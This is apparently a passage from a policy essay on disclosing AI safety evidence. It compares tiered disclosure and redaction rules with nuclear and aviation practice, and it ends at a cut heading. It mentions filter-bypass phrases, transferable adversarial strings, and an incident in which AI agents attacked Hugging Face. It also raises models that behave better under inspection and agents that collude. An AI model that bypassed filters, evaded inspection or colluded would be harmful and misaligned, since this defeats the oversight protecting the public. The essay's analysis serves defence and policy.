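An evaluator who finds a phrase that gets past a safety filter has to share it with the provider, so the filter can be repaired, and with the regulator, so the repair can be checked. But anyone else who reads the phrase can also use it to defeat the filter. Threat models and test logs pose the same problem on a larger scale, because they could give an attacker a complete list of a system's weak points. Providers therefore have a good reason to keep some safety evidence private, but they can also use it as an excuse to withhold evidence that would only embarrass them.

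A 1948 air crash shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether secrecy is protecting sensitive details or hiding a failure. A US Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a test of secret electronic equipment. Nine men died, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it contained military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. Decades later, a daughter of one of the engineers obtained a declassified copy. It revealed very little about the equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own orders required. In 2005 an appeals court rejected the families' claim of fraud, partly because even ordinary details of a B-29 might have been worth protecting in the early Cold War. An independent reader with access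 to the report could have settled in 1953 whether the secrecy was justified.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Suppose an internal report at the imaginary photo-editing service contains this sentence:

> Requests for clothes "made of glass" got past filter version 17 in 40% of attempts, because our new training method gave too little weight to rare phrases and because the team skipped its usual review to meet the launch date.

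Publishing the phrase would be dangerous because anyone could type it in. The training method may be a trade secret. Disclosing the skipped review would only embarrass the company. The 40% figure could attract attackers until the service repairs the filter, but is harmless after that. If the company blacks out the whole sentence "for public safety", that reason justifies hiding only three words of it.

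The reasons for keeping details private also last for different lengths of time. Once the filter is repaired, the phrase is much less useful to an attacker, unless it also works on other companies' filters. A training method can stay valuable for years. Embarrassment is never a good reason to keep a safety failure from the public, although it may be a reason to leave out an individual employee's name.

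Trade secrets are the easiest category to define too broadly. A company could argue that even its filter's failure rate is a trade secret, since a rival could use the figure in advertising. That may be true, but car makers could say the same about crash-test results, which governments publish.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists intellectual property, reputation and legal liability as separate worries for a company that reports safety problems, and treats misuse of the reported information as a further problem. Withholding the model's design from competitors protects intellectual property, and removing the company's name protects its reputation. Limited legal protection for companies that report could reduce the fear of lawsuits. None of these measures requires hiding the failure from the government.

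### Closed tests at nuclear plants

The NRC has a detailed description of the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. It treats this description as Safeguards Information, a legal category for security details that are sensitive but not classified. Only people who need this information for their work and have passed a background check may see it. Power companies hold it too, and the NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2024) tells inspectors how to check that the companies protect it. In March 2004 the NRC decided to stop releasing documents that could help an adversary, and it withdrew even the guidance its inspectors use to check how companies keep track of nuclear material.

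The NRC publishes the overall results of its mock attacks. Congress requires an annual report in two versions, one of them public. According to the public version for 2025, NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the agency ran 33 exercises that year, and the defenders were effective in 30 of them. One exercise was "marginal", meaning the attackers reached some of their target equipment, but not enough to cause serious damage. In the other two, the guards did not carry out their defence plan effectively. The public report doesn't name the sites or explain what went wrong. Those details are in a separate document that the NRC does not make public.

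A reader can therefore learn that about 6% of the exercises failed, and that there have been no more than two failures a year since 2018. This information is useful and gives an attacker almost no help. But the NRC also rated every one of those failures as having "very low" security significance, which is surprising for a failed defence. The ratings may be right, for example if the plant needed only a small correction, but the public cannot check them. When the NRC finds a more serious weakness at a plant, it discloses that the finding exists but not which of the three higher grades it received.

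Outsiders may soon have even less reason to trust the totals, because the NRC plans to stop running its own exercises after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. Instead, it would observe one exercise that the company runs at each site.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had access to the closed files. Its report *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) compared the attacker description that the NRC adopted in 2003 with its own threat analysts' first recommendations. The analysts had removed certain weapons from their draft after meetings with the industry, which had objected that some of the proposed threats were too expensive to defend against. The commissioners then left out two weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use. NRC officials said the analysts had changed their draft because of further study of the intelligence,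 and that the commissioners were judging what private guards could reasonably be expected to defeat. The auditors replied that the process gave the appearance of industry influence, and that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what was reasonable.

The public version of the audit names no weapons, but it still includes the most important information, that the NRC may have lowered its standard to suit the companies it regulates. Congress received the details in a classified version. The GAO also noted that secrecy made it hard for the NRC to calm public fears about plant security, because the agency could not show people the evidence.

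### Deadlines and transcripts

Software companies once had little reason to hurry when a researcher privately reported a flaw, and some threatened to sue. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher still reports the flaw privately but sets a date for publishing the details, which gives the company a reason to fix it quickly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that people can install the fix. Since 2025, it has also announced the affected company and product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details.

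The 90-day deadline is sometimes harsh. In October 2014 Google's Project Zero told Microsoft about a flaw in Windows. Microsoft planned to release its repair on 13 January 2015 and asked Google to wait, but Google published on 11 January, when the 90 days ran out. Microsoft complained that Google had put customers at risk by refusing to wait two more days. Google soon introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for companies about to release a repair. Without a fixed deadline, however, a company can keep asking for more time. Kierans and colleagues include coordinated disclosure, monitoring and a duty to repair among the practices on which cybersecurity bases liability.

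AI providers can adopt the deadline but not always the publication that follows it. When a researcher publishes an unrepaired software flaw, users can protect themselves by switching the program off, but the public can't protect itself against a published method of getting a model's help with a biological weapon. If a provider misses the deadline for a danger of that kind, its failure to act should be made public, and the regulator should order it to act if it has the power to do so, but the method should never be published. The deadline is also less useful for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the provider can't repair the copies that people already have.

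Aviation has another way of separating sensitive material from findings. American law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release cockpit sound recordings, which may contain a crew's last words, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. In 1988 a Delta airliner crashed on take-off at Dallas because its flaps were not set correctly, and 14 people died. The Board, rather than the airline or the pilots, decided what was relevant, and the transcript showed the pilots chatting with a flight attendant while they waited to depart. This was humiliating for them, but it helped explain how a trained crew could miss such a basic step.

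### Should a filter survive publication of its design?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. Modern encryption follows this principle. People trust the methods that protect online banking largely because they are public and specialists around the world have tried to break them. By the same reasoning, a provider's safeguard is probably weak if describing it would make it useless.

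The principle holds only partly for AI filters, because a filter has no key. Someone who learns a cipher's design still has to guess its key, a secret number with more possible values than any computer could try, and the owner can replace the key in seconds if it leaks. A filter's owner instead has to keep the filter's mistakes secret. Anyone with an account can search for those mistakes with little effort, and someone with a copy of the filter can try millions of phrases without risking a ban. Even access to a similar system may help. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to compute strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial models whose workings they could not see, though rarely on Claude.

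Repairs can also be slow. A provider can block one phrase in minutes, but covering every variation may require retraining the model, and a hasty repair may block harmless questions from students and doctors.

A provider can still publish a safety filter's purpose, general design and test results. Anthropic has described the general design of its *Constitutional Classifiers++* and reported that about 1,700 hours of attacks uncovered one high-risk vulnerability. That result helps a regulator judge how strong the filter is but is of almost no use to an attacker. Describing the vulnerability would have given every reader what those attacks took so long to find. The filter's weights, the exact scores at which it blocks a request, and any working way past it should therefore stay private.

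Since probing takes little effort, a provider should also assume that somebody else will eventually find the same weakness. Secrecy gives the provider time to fix it, but the provider still needs to fix it.

### What AI rules allow providers to withhold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a provider redact the documents it must publish only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A provider therefore cannot redact information just to avoid embarrassment. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

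The weakness is that the company doesn't have to send the full text to anyone. The Attorney General could demand it in an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect an improper redaction, and the best evidence might be in the redacted text. The law's ban on materially misleading statements helps a little, because a company that published its good test results and redacted the bad ones might well violate it.

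The incident reports and internal-use assessments that companies send to the state are exempt from California's public-records law, and so are reports from employees. The state must restrict the internal-use assessments to staff with a specific need to know. The legislature justified the exemption by saying disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill originally required companies to publish their internal-use assessments, but amendments made the summaries of those assessments confidential.

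That reasoning justifies withholding a working exploit, but not an entire report. The exemption protects a provider's account of why its staff ignored an alert as much as the technical details of the attack, and it has no end date, so both can stay private even years after the repair. From 2027, the public gets an annual summary that combines incidents and removes names. Because so few companies are large enough to be covered, the summary may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous.

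Martinez (2025) raises the opposite concern, that a provider reporting to the state may have to choose between breaking the law and breaking a non-disclosure agreement with a supplier or evaluator, because the right to redact applies only to published documents. The conflict is probably manageable for incidents, because the state's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. A provider can usually supply this without revealing a supplier's technology. Future contracts could also permit any disclosure the law requires.

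Under the EU Code, providers send the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, secure it against intruders, and delete it when they no longer need it. This arrangement is better than California's because officials can compare the public and private versions without first opening an investigation.

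Public access is less certain. Under the Code, signatories commit to publishing summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may leave out details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. A provider could decide that no summary is necessary, and unless the AI Office objected, the public would have no way to learn what had been withheld.

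AI providers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also agreed to share information with one another about weaknesses in their safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate their models, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories. It found no public sign that xAI systematically shares such information, and says it is unclear how the agreement works or how much companies use it. The Forum could clear up some of this by publishing how many warnings its members exchange each year and how quickly they respond, without describing the warnings themselves.

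Kolt and colleagues propose a fuller arrangement, in which only governments would learn how a provider built its model. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would all receive test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would have to contribute information to receive any. This rule gives companies a reason to join, but it shouldn't apply to urgent warnings. If the same trick gets several companies' models to help with a biological weapon, failing to warn one of those companies because it never joined would endanger the public more than the company.

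### Readers of the full text

An independent reviewer has to compare the full text with the published version. METR did this for its own report on the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI redacted the report. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy includes this kind of review, at least in some circumstances. Outside reviewers get a risk report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment of the company's reasoning.

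The outside reviewer's verdict is most useful when it is specific. If the reviewer says only that "the redactions are reasonable," the public has to trust the reviewer completely. It might be better to report that the company removed 14 passages, of which 11 describe ways around safeguards and two describe training methods, and that the reviewer disagrees with the last removal because it conceals a missed deadline. American courts have required something similar in disputes over government records since *Vaughn v. Rosen* in 1973. Agencies must list the documents or passages they are withholding and give a reason for each, and a judge can also read the disputed text in private.

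Brundage and colleagues want companies to give full audit reports to their boards and executives and, "in some cases", to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. Only part of the audit team would see extremely sensitive material, and they would see it on the company's premises. These are sensible precautions, but a regulator should always be able to read the full report, because a board that has just approved a product launch has a reason to keep a bad report quiet.

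### An example of tiered disclosure

Tiered disclosure means giving the public, regulators and vetted specialists different amounts of detail about the same finding. For example, an outside evaluator might find a repeatable way past a chatbot's filter for biological weapons. The evaluator would tell the provider everything the same day, and the other groups would learn what they need in stages.

| Recipient | When | What they learn | What they don't get |
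|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Within 24 hours | That a repeatable bypass exists, how serious it is and which products it affects; named officials may study the method on a secure computer | A copy to take away |
| Vetted biologists | Within 3 days | The chatbot's answers, so that they can judge whether these would really help someone make a weapon | The method |
| Vetted filter specialists | Within 3 days | The method, demonstrated on harmless questions, so that they can test the repair | The dangerous answers |
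| Other providers | Within 3 days | The type of weakness and a harmless test for it, sent to one named security contact | The dangerous answers |
| Public | After the repair, or after 30 days at the latest | What failed, for how long, and what the provider did | The method and the answers |

Because the two groups of specialists are separated, neither receives complete instructions for exploiting the weakness. The arrangement is weaker for the other providers, because a skilled engineer could work out much of the method from a harmless test. The risk seems worth taking, since their products may have the same weakness.

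The provider should block the method within a day or two, even if the block is crude and makes the chatbot refuse many ordinary biology questions. It can't leave the filter open for 30 days while it looks for a perfect repair, because the public notice might then announce a weakness that still exists. If the provider can't block the method at all, the regulator has to decide whether the chatbot may keep answering biology questions.

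The public notice might read:

> On 4 March, outside evaluators found a repeatable way past our filter for biological weapons. They needed 60 hours to find it, and it worked in 18 of 20 attempts. The weakness had existed since we updated the filter on 2 January. We blocked the method on 6 March by refusing more biology questions, including harmless ones, and fully repaired the filter on 25 March. The evaluators then spent another 60 hours attacking the repaired filter without success. We found no sign that anyone else had used the method, but our records go back only 30 days.

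An attacker can't learn what to type from the provider's statement, but a reader can see that the filter was open for 63 days and that the provider can't account for about half of them. A reader can also judge the repair. If successful attacks turn up at random, 60 hours without one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 20 hours. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, which a reader couldn't have known if the statement had said only that "extensive testing confirmed the fix".

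After 90 days, the evaluator would publish a fuller report on why the January update broke the filter and why the provider's own tests missed it. The report would list the redactions, with the evaluator's opinion of each. If the cause was a cancelled test, the evaluator should say so in the report.

### Leaks, excessive redaction and silence

Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and regulators have leaked information before. A 2004 audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General found cases in which staff of the agency and of the companies it licenses had given Safeguards Information to people who were not authorised to see it, and found that nobody was in overall charge of the rules. The office's follow-up, *Audit of NRC’s Protection of Safeguards Information (SGI)*, found improvements but still recommended a single point of contact for reports of such releases and a numbering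 system to track them.

Central collections of weaknesses attract attackers too. In January 2024, intruders broke into a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency system where chemical plants had filed their security plans and vulnerability assessments. The agency found no evidence that anyone had taken the data, but warned the companies that the intruders might have accessed it.

An AI regulator can reduce this risk by leaving the most dangerous records on the provider's premises and sending officials to read them there. The provider would have to store the records where it can't alter them, and the regulator would need to keep its own hash of each file so it could detect any change. The regulator could then hold thousands of test results without holding any working exploits.

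Leaks can also spoil a test. In one mock attack the GAO observed, information about the planned scenario was poorly protected, and the guards may have performed better because they knew what was coming. An AI provider that learned a regulator's test questions in advance could train its filter to block only those questions. Regulators therefore have to keep some secrets from the companies they inspect, at least until the test is over.

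Excessive redaction is harder to prevent, because the people who decide what to black out may lose their jobs if they reveal too much and are rarely punished for hiding too much. Even honest officials and engineers with nothing to cover up will therefore tend to over-redact. It would help if every redaction made to prevent misuse expired after a year unless the provider showed that the method of misuse still worked somewhere. A regulator could also read a random sample of the full documents, publish how often it disagreed with a company's redactions, and fine any company that had labelled an embarrassing fact as a danger to the public.

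Fines for poor redaction would not help if a company never creates the evidence. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Tiered disclosure reduces this problem because most results never reach the public in full, but it works only alongside a rule that makes specific tests compulsory.

Contracts can also keep a failure out of every tier. Under SB 53, a provider may not stop employees from taking serious safety concerns to the Attorney General or federal authorities, but this covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed, and an outside evaluator's staff are not the provider's employees. An evaluator whose contract requires the provider's permission to publish might therefore find a serious weakness, see the provider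 do nothing about it, and risk a lawsuit by warning anyone else.

Two rights for evaluators would fix most of this. An evaluator should be able to give a regulator any safety finding in full, whatever its contract says. It should also always be free to tell the public that it has made a serious finding, whether the provider has fixed the problem, and whether it agrees with the redactions. A provider may reasonably object that an evaluator could use such a statement to damage it unfairly, since the provider can't publish the details in its own defence. But the regulator would have the full record and could say publicly who was right.

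## Where does the comparison with aviation and nuclear power break down?

New rights for evaluators would achieve little if AI were too different from aircraft and reactors for the older industries' methods to work. Critics can point out, for example, that an airliner, unlike an AI model, has one purpose, has parts that fail at known rates, and cannot be downloaded. Some of these differences are serious, but several of the usual objections are about nuclear weapons, which governments control differently from nuclear power.

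### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern the first years of the atomic age, rivalry between great powers, or treaties. A newer, smaller group concerns domestic safety rules, and Hatz describes this group as "quite optimistic" that AI regulators can adapt proven methods.

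Researchers in that group want risk limits, a strong safety culture and incident reporting. They also want oversight from development onwards and one outside body with a clear mandate to audit companies or respond to incidents. Some also look to nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator alone responsible, caps what it owes and requires insurance.

Researchers are more sceptical about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors cannot count copies of an AI model's files the way they can weigh uranium. This is a good objection to a treaty on secret AI projects, but it has little force against licensing, because companies have to sell chatbots openly, just as they do electricity.

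Hatz sets out these lessons but does not test them. She notes that nobody can rerun history to see, for example, how the 1970s would have gone without a nuclear regulator, and that a single case is a weak basis for a general rule. Incident reporting has the best support, because it has helped two very different industries and because staff at OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The case for a single oversight body is weaker, since American aviation deliberately separates its accident investigators from its regulator. Numerical risk targets have the least support, because meltdowns have been more frequent than the targets allow.

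### A machine without a stated purpose

An airliner's flight manual gives its maximum speed, altitude and weight, and the manufacturer has to prove the airliner safe only within those limits. A general-purpose AI model has no such manual. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that it therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which it is used.

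Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email itself may be an ordinary request to click on a link, and the model that writes it has no access to the page. The model therefore couldn't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write emails altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where the attack arrives, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Rules aimed at AI providers would not cover these defences.

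They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included sexual images of adults who had not consented, but withdrew that example because a model cannot determine who has consented. A provider can still refuse to make any nude pictures, which they consider worthwhile. The photo-editing service can set a strict limit on its filters because refusing every such request does little harm to society.

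A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this but argues that some safeguards belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also support more duties for providers than their title suggests. They think it is much easier to spot a criminal from hundreds of requests by one account than by judging each request separately, and they want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They add that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. Nobody was misusing OpenAI's agents, for example, when they attacked Hugging Face.

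The FAA regulates aircraft manufacturers, but it also licenses airlines, pilots and mechanics. AI rules could likewise put duties on a hospital that installs a chatbot or a company that sells synthetic DNA. Medicine offers a way to handle a product with many uses. American regulators approve a drug for stated conditions, but doctors may prescribe it for others. A 2006 estimate put the share of such prescriptions at about one in five. The manufacturer has to prove the drug safe and effective only for the stated uses, but it must report serious unexpected harm from any use. An AI provider could similarly make a safety case for the uses it advertises and monitor the rest.

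### Learned behaviour and the insider threat

A failure rate measured on one batch of pumps holds for others of the same design, but one measured on an AI model may not hold after the next round of training. Some AI safety researchers think this makes safety engineering the wrong field to copy. Engineers understand the many parts of an airliner, and the difficulty is managing how they fit together. An AI agent may consist of just a model and a few tools, with nearly all the danger in the model, which nobody understands. On this view, the model might also work against its owner, like an employee with keys to the building who is planning a theft. Unlike a worn mechanical part, it might behave better when it is being inspected.

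But aviation and nuclear power have faced threats from insiders too. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted armoured cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain, then flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. In August 2014 somebody drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, and the reactor stayed shut for months. Operators respond to such threats by vetting staff, limiting access, watching for changes in behaviour, and requiring two people for sensitive tasks.

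AI providers can copy most of these measures, though the two-person rule loses much of its value. The rule works because two employees seldom share a bad intention, but two copies of a model may well have the same harmful tendency. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists too much connection and similarity between agents as a risk in itself, because bad behaviour then spreads faster among them. However, a provider can record everything an agent writes and test it 10,000 times with the same opportunity to misbehave, which no employer can do with a person.

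Safety engineers also have an answer to the lack of known failure rates. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces system safety to the aviation and aerospace industry of the 1950s, when machines had become too complex for traditional methods. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that because risk depends on a system's structure, defences should go where that structure makes them most useful. It also argues that AI developers neglect this. An opinion article in the Military Times accepts that unpredictable software is new in high-stakes settings, but points out that AI can act only through people, procedures and machines that fail in familiar ways.

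This reply is sound but incomplete. A hazard analysis can show where to put a barrier around an untrustworthy model, but not how hard the model will try to get past it.

### When the first accident may be the last

Aviation became safe largely by studying its failures. Macrae dates the first independent air crash investigation to 1912. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that commercial passengers' risk of death per boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Each crash was terrible for those involved, but the industry survived it and could change its designs. AI providers can learn this way about fraud or escaped agents, but not about an engineered pandemic.

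A clean safety record gives little assurance that an accident won't happen. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in January 1986. The rubber seals in shuttle boosters had been damaged on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, see the same pattern at AI companies. They argue that an organisation can complete every safety process it has and still cause a catastrophe.

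The nuclear industry offers a partial solution, since it has had too few meltdowns to learn from meltdowns alone. For each serious fault at a plant, the NRC calculates the chance that it would have led to core damage, and calls the event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. For the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, the figure was about six in 1,000. Investigators can therefore rank near misses by how likely they were to lead to core damage.

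After an AI agent escapes, a regulator could likewise ask what else would have had to fail before people died. It would lack failure rates like those recorded for pumps, so it could not calculate the probability of deaths, but a list of the safeguards that had not failed would still be useful. This method does not help when harm occurs without earlier near misses, or when a model hides them. To guard against those cases, the provider has to limit what the model can do or access before anything goes wrong.

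### Will networks of agents fail whatever the management?

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. The sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory of normal accidents on cases like this. He argued that some systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways no operator can foresee, and so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A major accident in such a system becomes more likely over time whatever anyone does to improve safety, according to *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary by the American health agency AHRQ.

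In Perrow's view, better management can't solve this because the two properties require opposite kinds of management. As *Machine Failing* (2024) explains, tight coupling requires central control, since small mishaps escalate quickly, while complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot who understand the system. Extra safeguards add parts that can interact in new ways. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

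Researchers at Berkeley disagreed after studying air traffic control, a nuclear plant and American aircraft carriers. On a carrier's deck, the most junior sailor can stop a landing, and when operations speed up, authority passes to whoever knows most. The researchers called such places high-reliability organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, and commitment to resilience among the habits of such organisations.

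Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing a fence and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots in nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway before a car raced out to stop them. Sagan found many such incidents and sided mostly with Perrow. But none led to an accidental nuclear explosion, so an optimist can read the same history as a success.

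Perrow's theory predicts that networks of AI agents will fail in ways that testing each agent would not reveal. *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018) was an early application of the theory to networked AI. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a system of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system of agents". *EAIR* (2026) cites a study in which groups of agents colluded, conformed and deferred to authority fairly often, despite safeguards on the individual agents. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesizes that even perfectly aligned agents could fail as a group.

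High reliability theory predicts that a provider can run such a network safely if its staff understand the network, practise for trouble and have the authority to stop it. These conditions may be hard to maintain. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times, while an AI provider may replace its model within weeks. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) discusses a proposal by the engineer Boris Tane to let agents handle failures in live software and call a person only when a failure is new. That person would have little practice at handling failures and would be called only for the hardest ones.

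*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly warns that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to an AI system has to show which interactions caused the trouble. The Hugging Face attack meets this requirement in one respect, because the agents' message board was a connection nobody had planned. But the coupling was loose, since staff received three warnings and had two months to step in. Cook cautions in *How Complex Systems Fail* that reviewers nearly always find earlier warnings after an accident, because complex systems always contain flaws. Even so, a well-run airline would have stopped flying after the third warning. The incident fits high reliability theory better than Perrow's, though a faster network might leave staff no time to react.

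Both theories support loosening the coupling, for example by limiting how many agents can communicate and by delaying irreversible actions. They differ on whether any amount of care can make the largest networks acceptable.

### Published weights and foreign rivals

The FAA could ground the DC-10 because it knew where every American DC-10 was. Once a provider publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and use further training to remove the safeguards. The provider can't monitor those copies for misuse, fix their flaws or switch them off, and a recall order would remove only the copies whose owners obeyed it.

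Before publication, the provider and the regulator can still test the model with its safeguards removed, since somebody will remove them, and assess how much danger it adds to what is already available. Narayanan and Kapoor helped develop this test of "marginal risk". In 2024 they judged the added risk from open models to be low for finding software flaws and substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. The judgement about software is now out of date, because GPT-6 Cyber has since helped develop exploits for hundreds of previously unknown flaws.

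A careful decision by one provider gains only time if another soon publishes an equally capable model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, expects the cost of reproducing a demonstrated ability to keep falling, so that more and more of the people who want it could afford it. Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore focus on resilience, such as better security for hospitals and power grids and stricter screening of DNA orders. They also fear that a government that licenses models would end up controlling what researchers may publish.

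Resilience is necessary in any case, but a few extra months help if defenders use them to repair their software, as Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede. Resilience also does nothing about an agent that behaves unsafely inside its developer's laboratory.

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) extends the objection to whole countries. He accepts that governments can regulate domestic use of AI but doubts that they can restrain its development, because AI brings military power as well as better medicine, and countries tend to abandon agreements that become burdensome. He argues that democracies would visibly follow the rules while secretive states ignored them.

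Aviation and nuclear power suggest that Koonin is too pessimistic about shared safety standards. At Chicago in 1944, governments failed to settle who could fly which routes, but they agreed on standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The FAA stops airlines from adding American routes if their home regulator falls below international standards. David Victor notes in the L.A. Times that the American nuclear industry's peer-review body became the model for a global one that helps review nearly every reactor. The global body held its founding meeting in Moscow in 1989, during the Cold War. These schemes worked because members benefited from joining. They give a government no leverage over a laboratory that wants neither foreign customers nor advice, so Koonin's objection still applies in that case.

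### What regulation did to nuclear power

American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, and the industry has long blamed the regulator. The complaint is partly fair. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules while plants were under construction, particularly after Three Mile Island, and builders had to redo finished work. Delays also raised costs because the owners were paying interest on billions of dollars of loans.

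Other evidence suggests that builders were partly responsible for the rising costs. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that costs had risen much less in many other countries and had fallen in South Korea, which also regulates its reactors. Critics objected that these figures left out interest and so did not show the cost of delay. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than twice the original estimate and started about seven years late, partly because construction began before the detailed design was complete.

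Getting new designs approved has also been difficult. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first application. The NRC certified the design in January 2023, but by then NuScale's first customer wanted a more powerful version, which needed another approval. The project was cancelled that November, mainly because the expected price of its electricity had risen and too few utilities had signed up.

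A regulator that counts only a technology's accidents can miss the harm done by the alternatives to it. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. Similarly, a rule that delays a useful medical model could cause more deaths than it prevents. Howell, in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, recalls early laws that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car. The laws made cars safer by limiting them to walking pace, which removed their main advantage.

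Fixed compliance costs are a danger to small AI providers. If a full safety case cost $5 million, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $5 billion, but half at one with revenue of $10 million. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find because neither American nor EU law requires approval before release. Aviation eases the burden by applying lighter rules to some aircraft. Since 2004, makers of light sport aircraft have been able to declare that they meet an industry standard instead of getting a type certificate.

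AI laws similarly exempt small companies, by revenue or computing power. But the exemption gets riskier as training takes less computation. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today may take a tenth as many in a few years. It would then fall below California's threshold but be just as dangerous. To cover such models, legislators would have to add a test of what a model can do.

### Waiting for evidence

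Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for proof of harm before regulating, which these costs seem to make reasonable, can prevent the proof from ever appearing. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help someone sue the company.

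Their solution relies on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, such as whether it may release a certain model. Process rules govern how it works, for example by requiring it to register a model, assess the risks or report incidents. They argue that uncertainty about the risks is a fair reason to postpone a ban, but a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such duties. In response to the complaint that the duties are a burden, they say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out even the most demanding ones.

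That answer works for the largest companies but barely addresses a firm with 20 employees. Casper and colleagues also call the downside of registering too many companies "practically negligible", but the nuclear industry's experience with paperwork gives some reason to doubt this. A high threshold avoids most of these problems.

Their distinction between process rules and substantive rules also applies within the safety-critical model. Threat models, versioned controls, incident reviews and regulator access are all process rules, so the argument supports introducing them now. A failure threshold is a substantive rule, because a provider that fails it has to halt a release, and it therefore needs evidence about the particular danger. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose broad limits on releases, but they count transparency and auditing among the measures that both sides of the debate support.

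### How much of the model survives?

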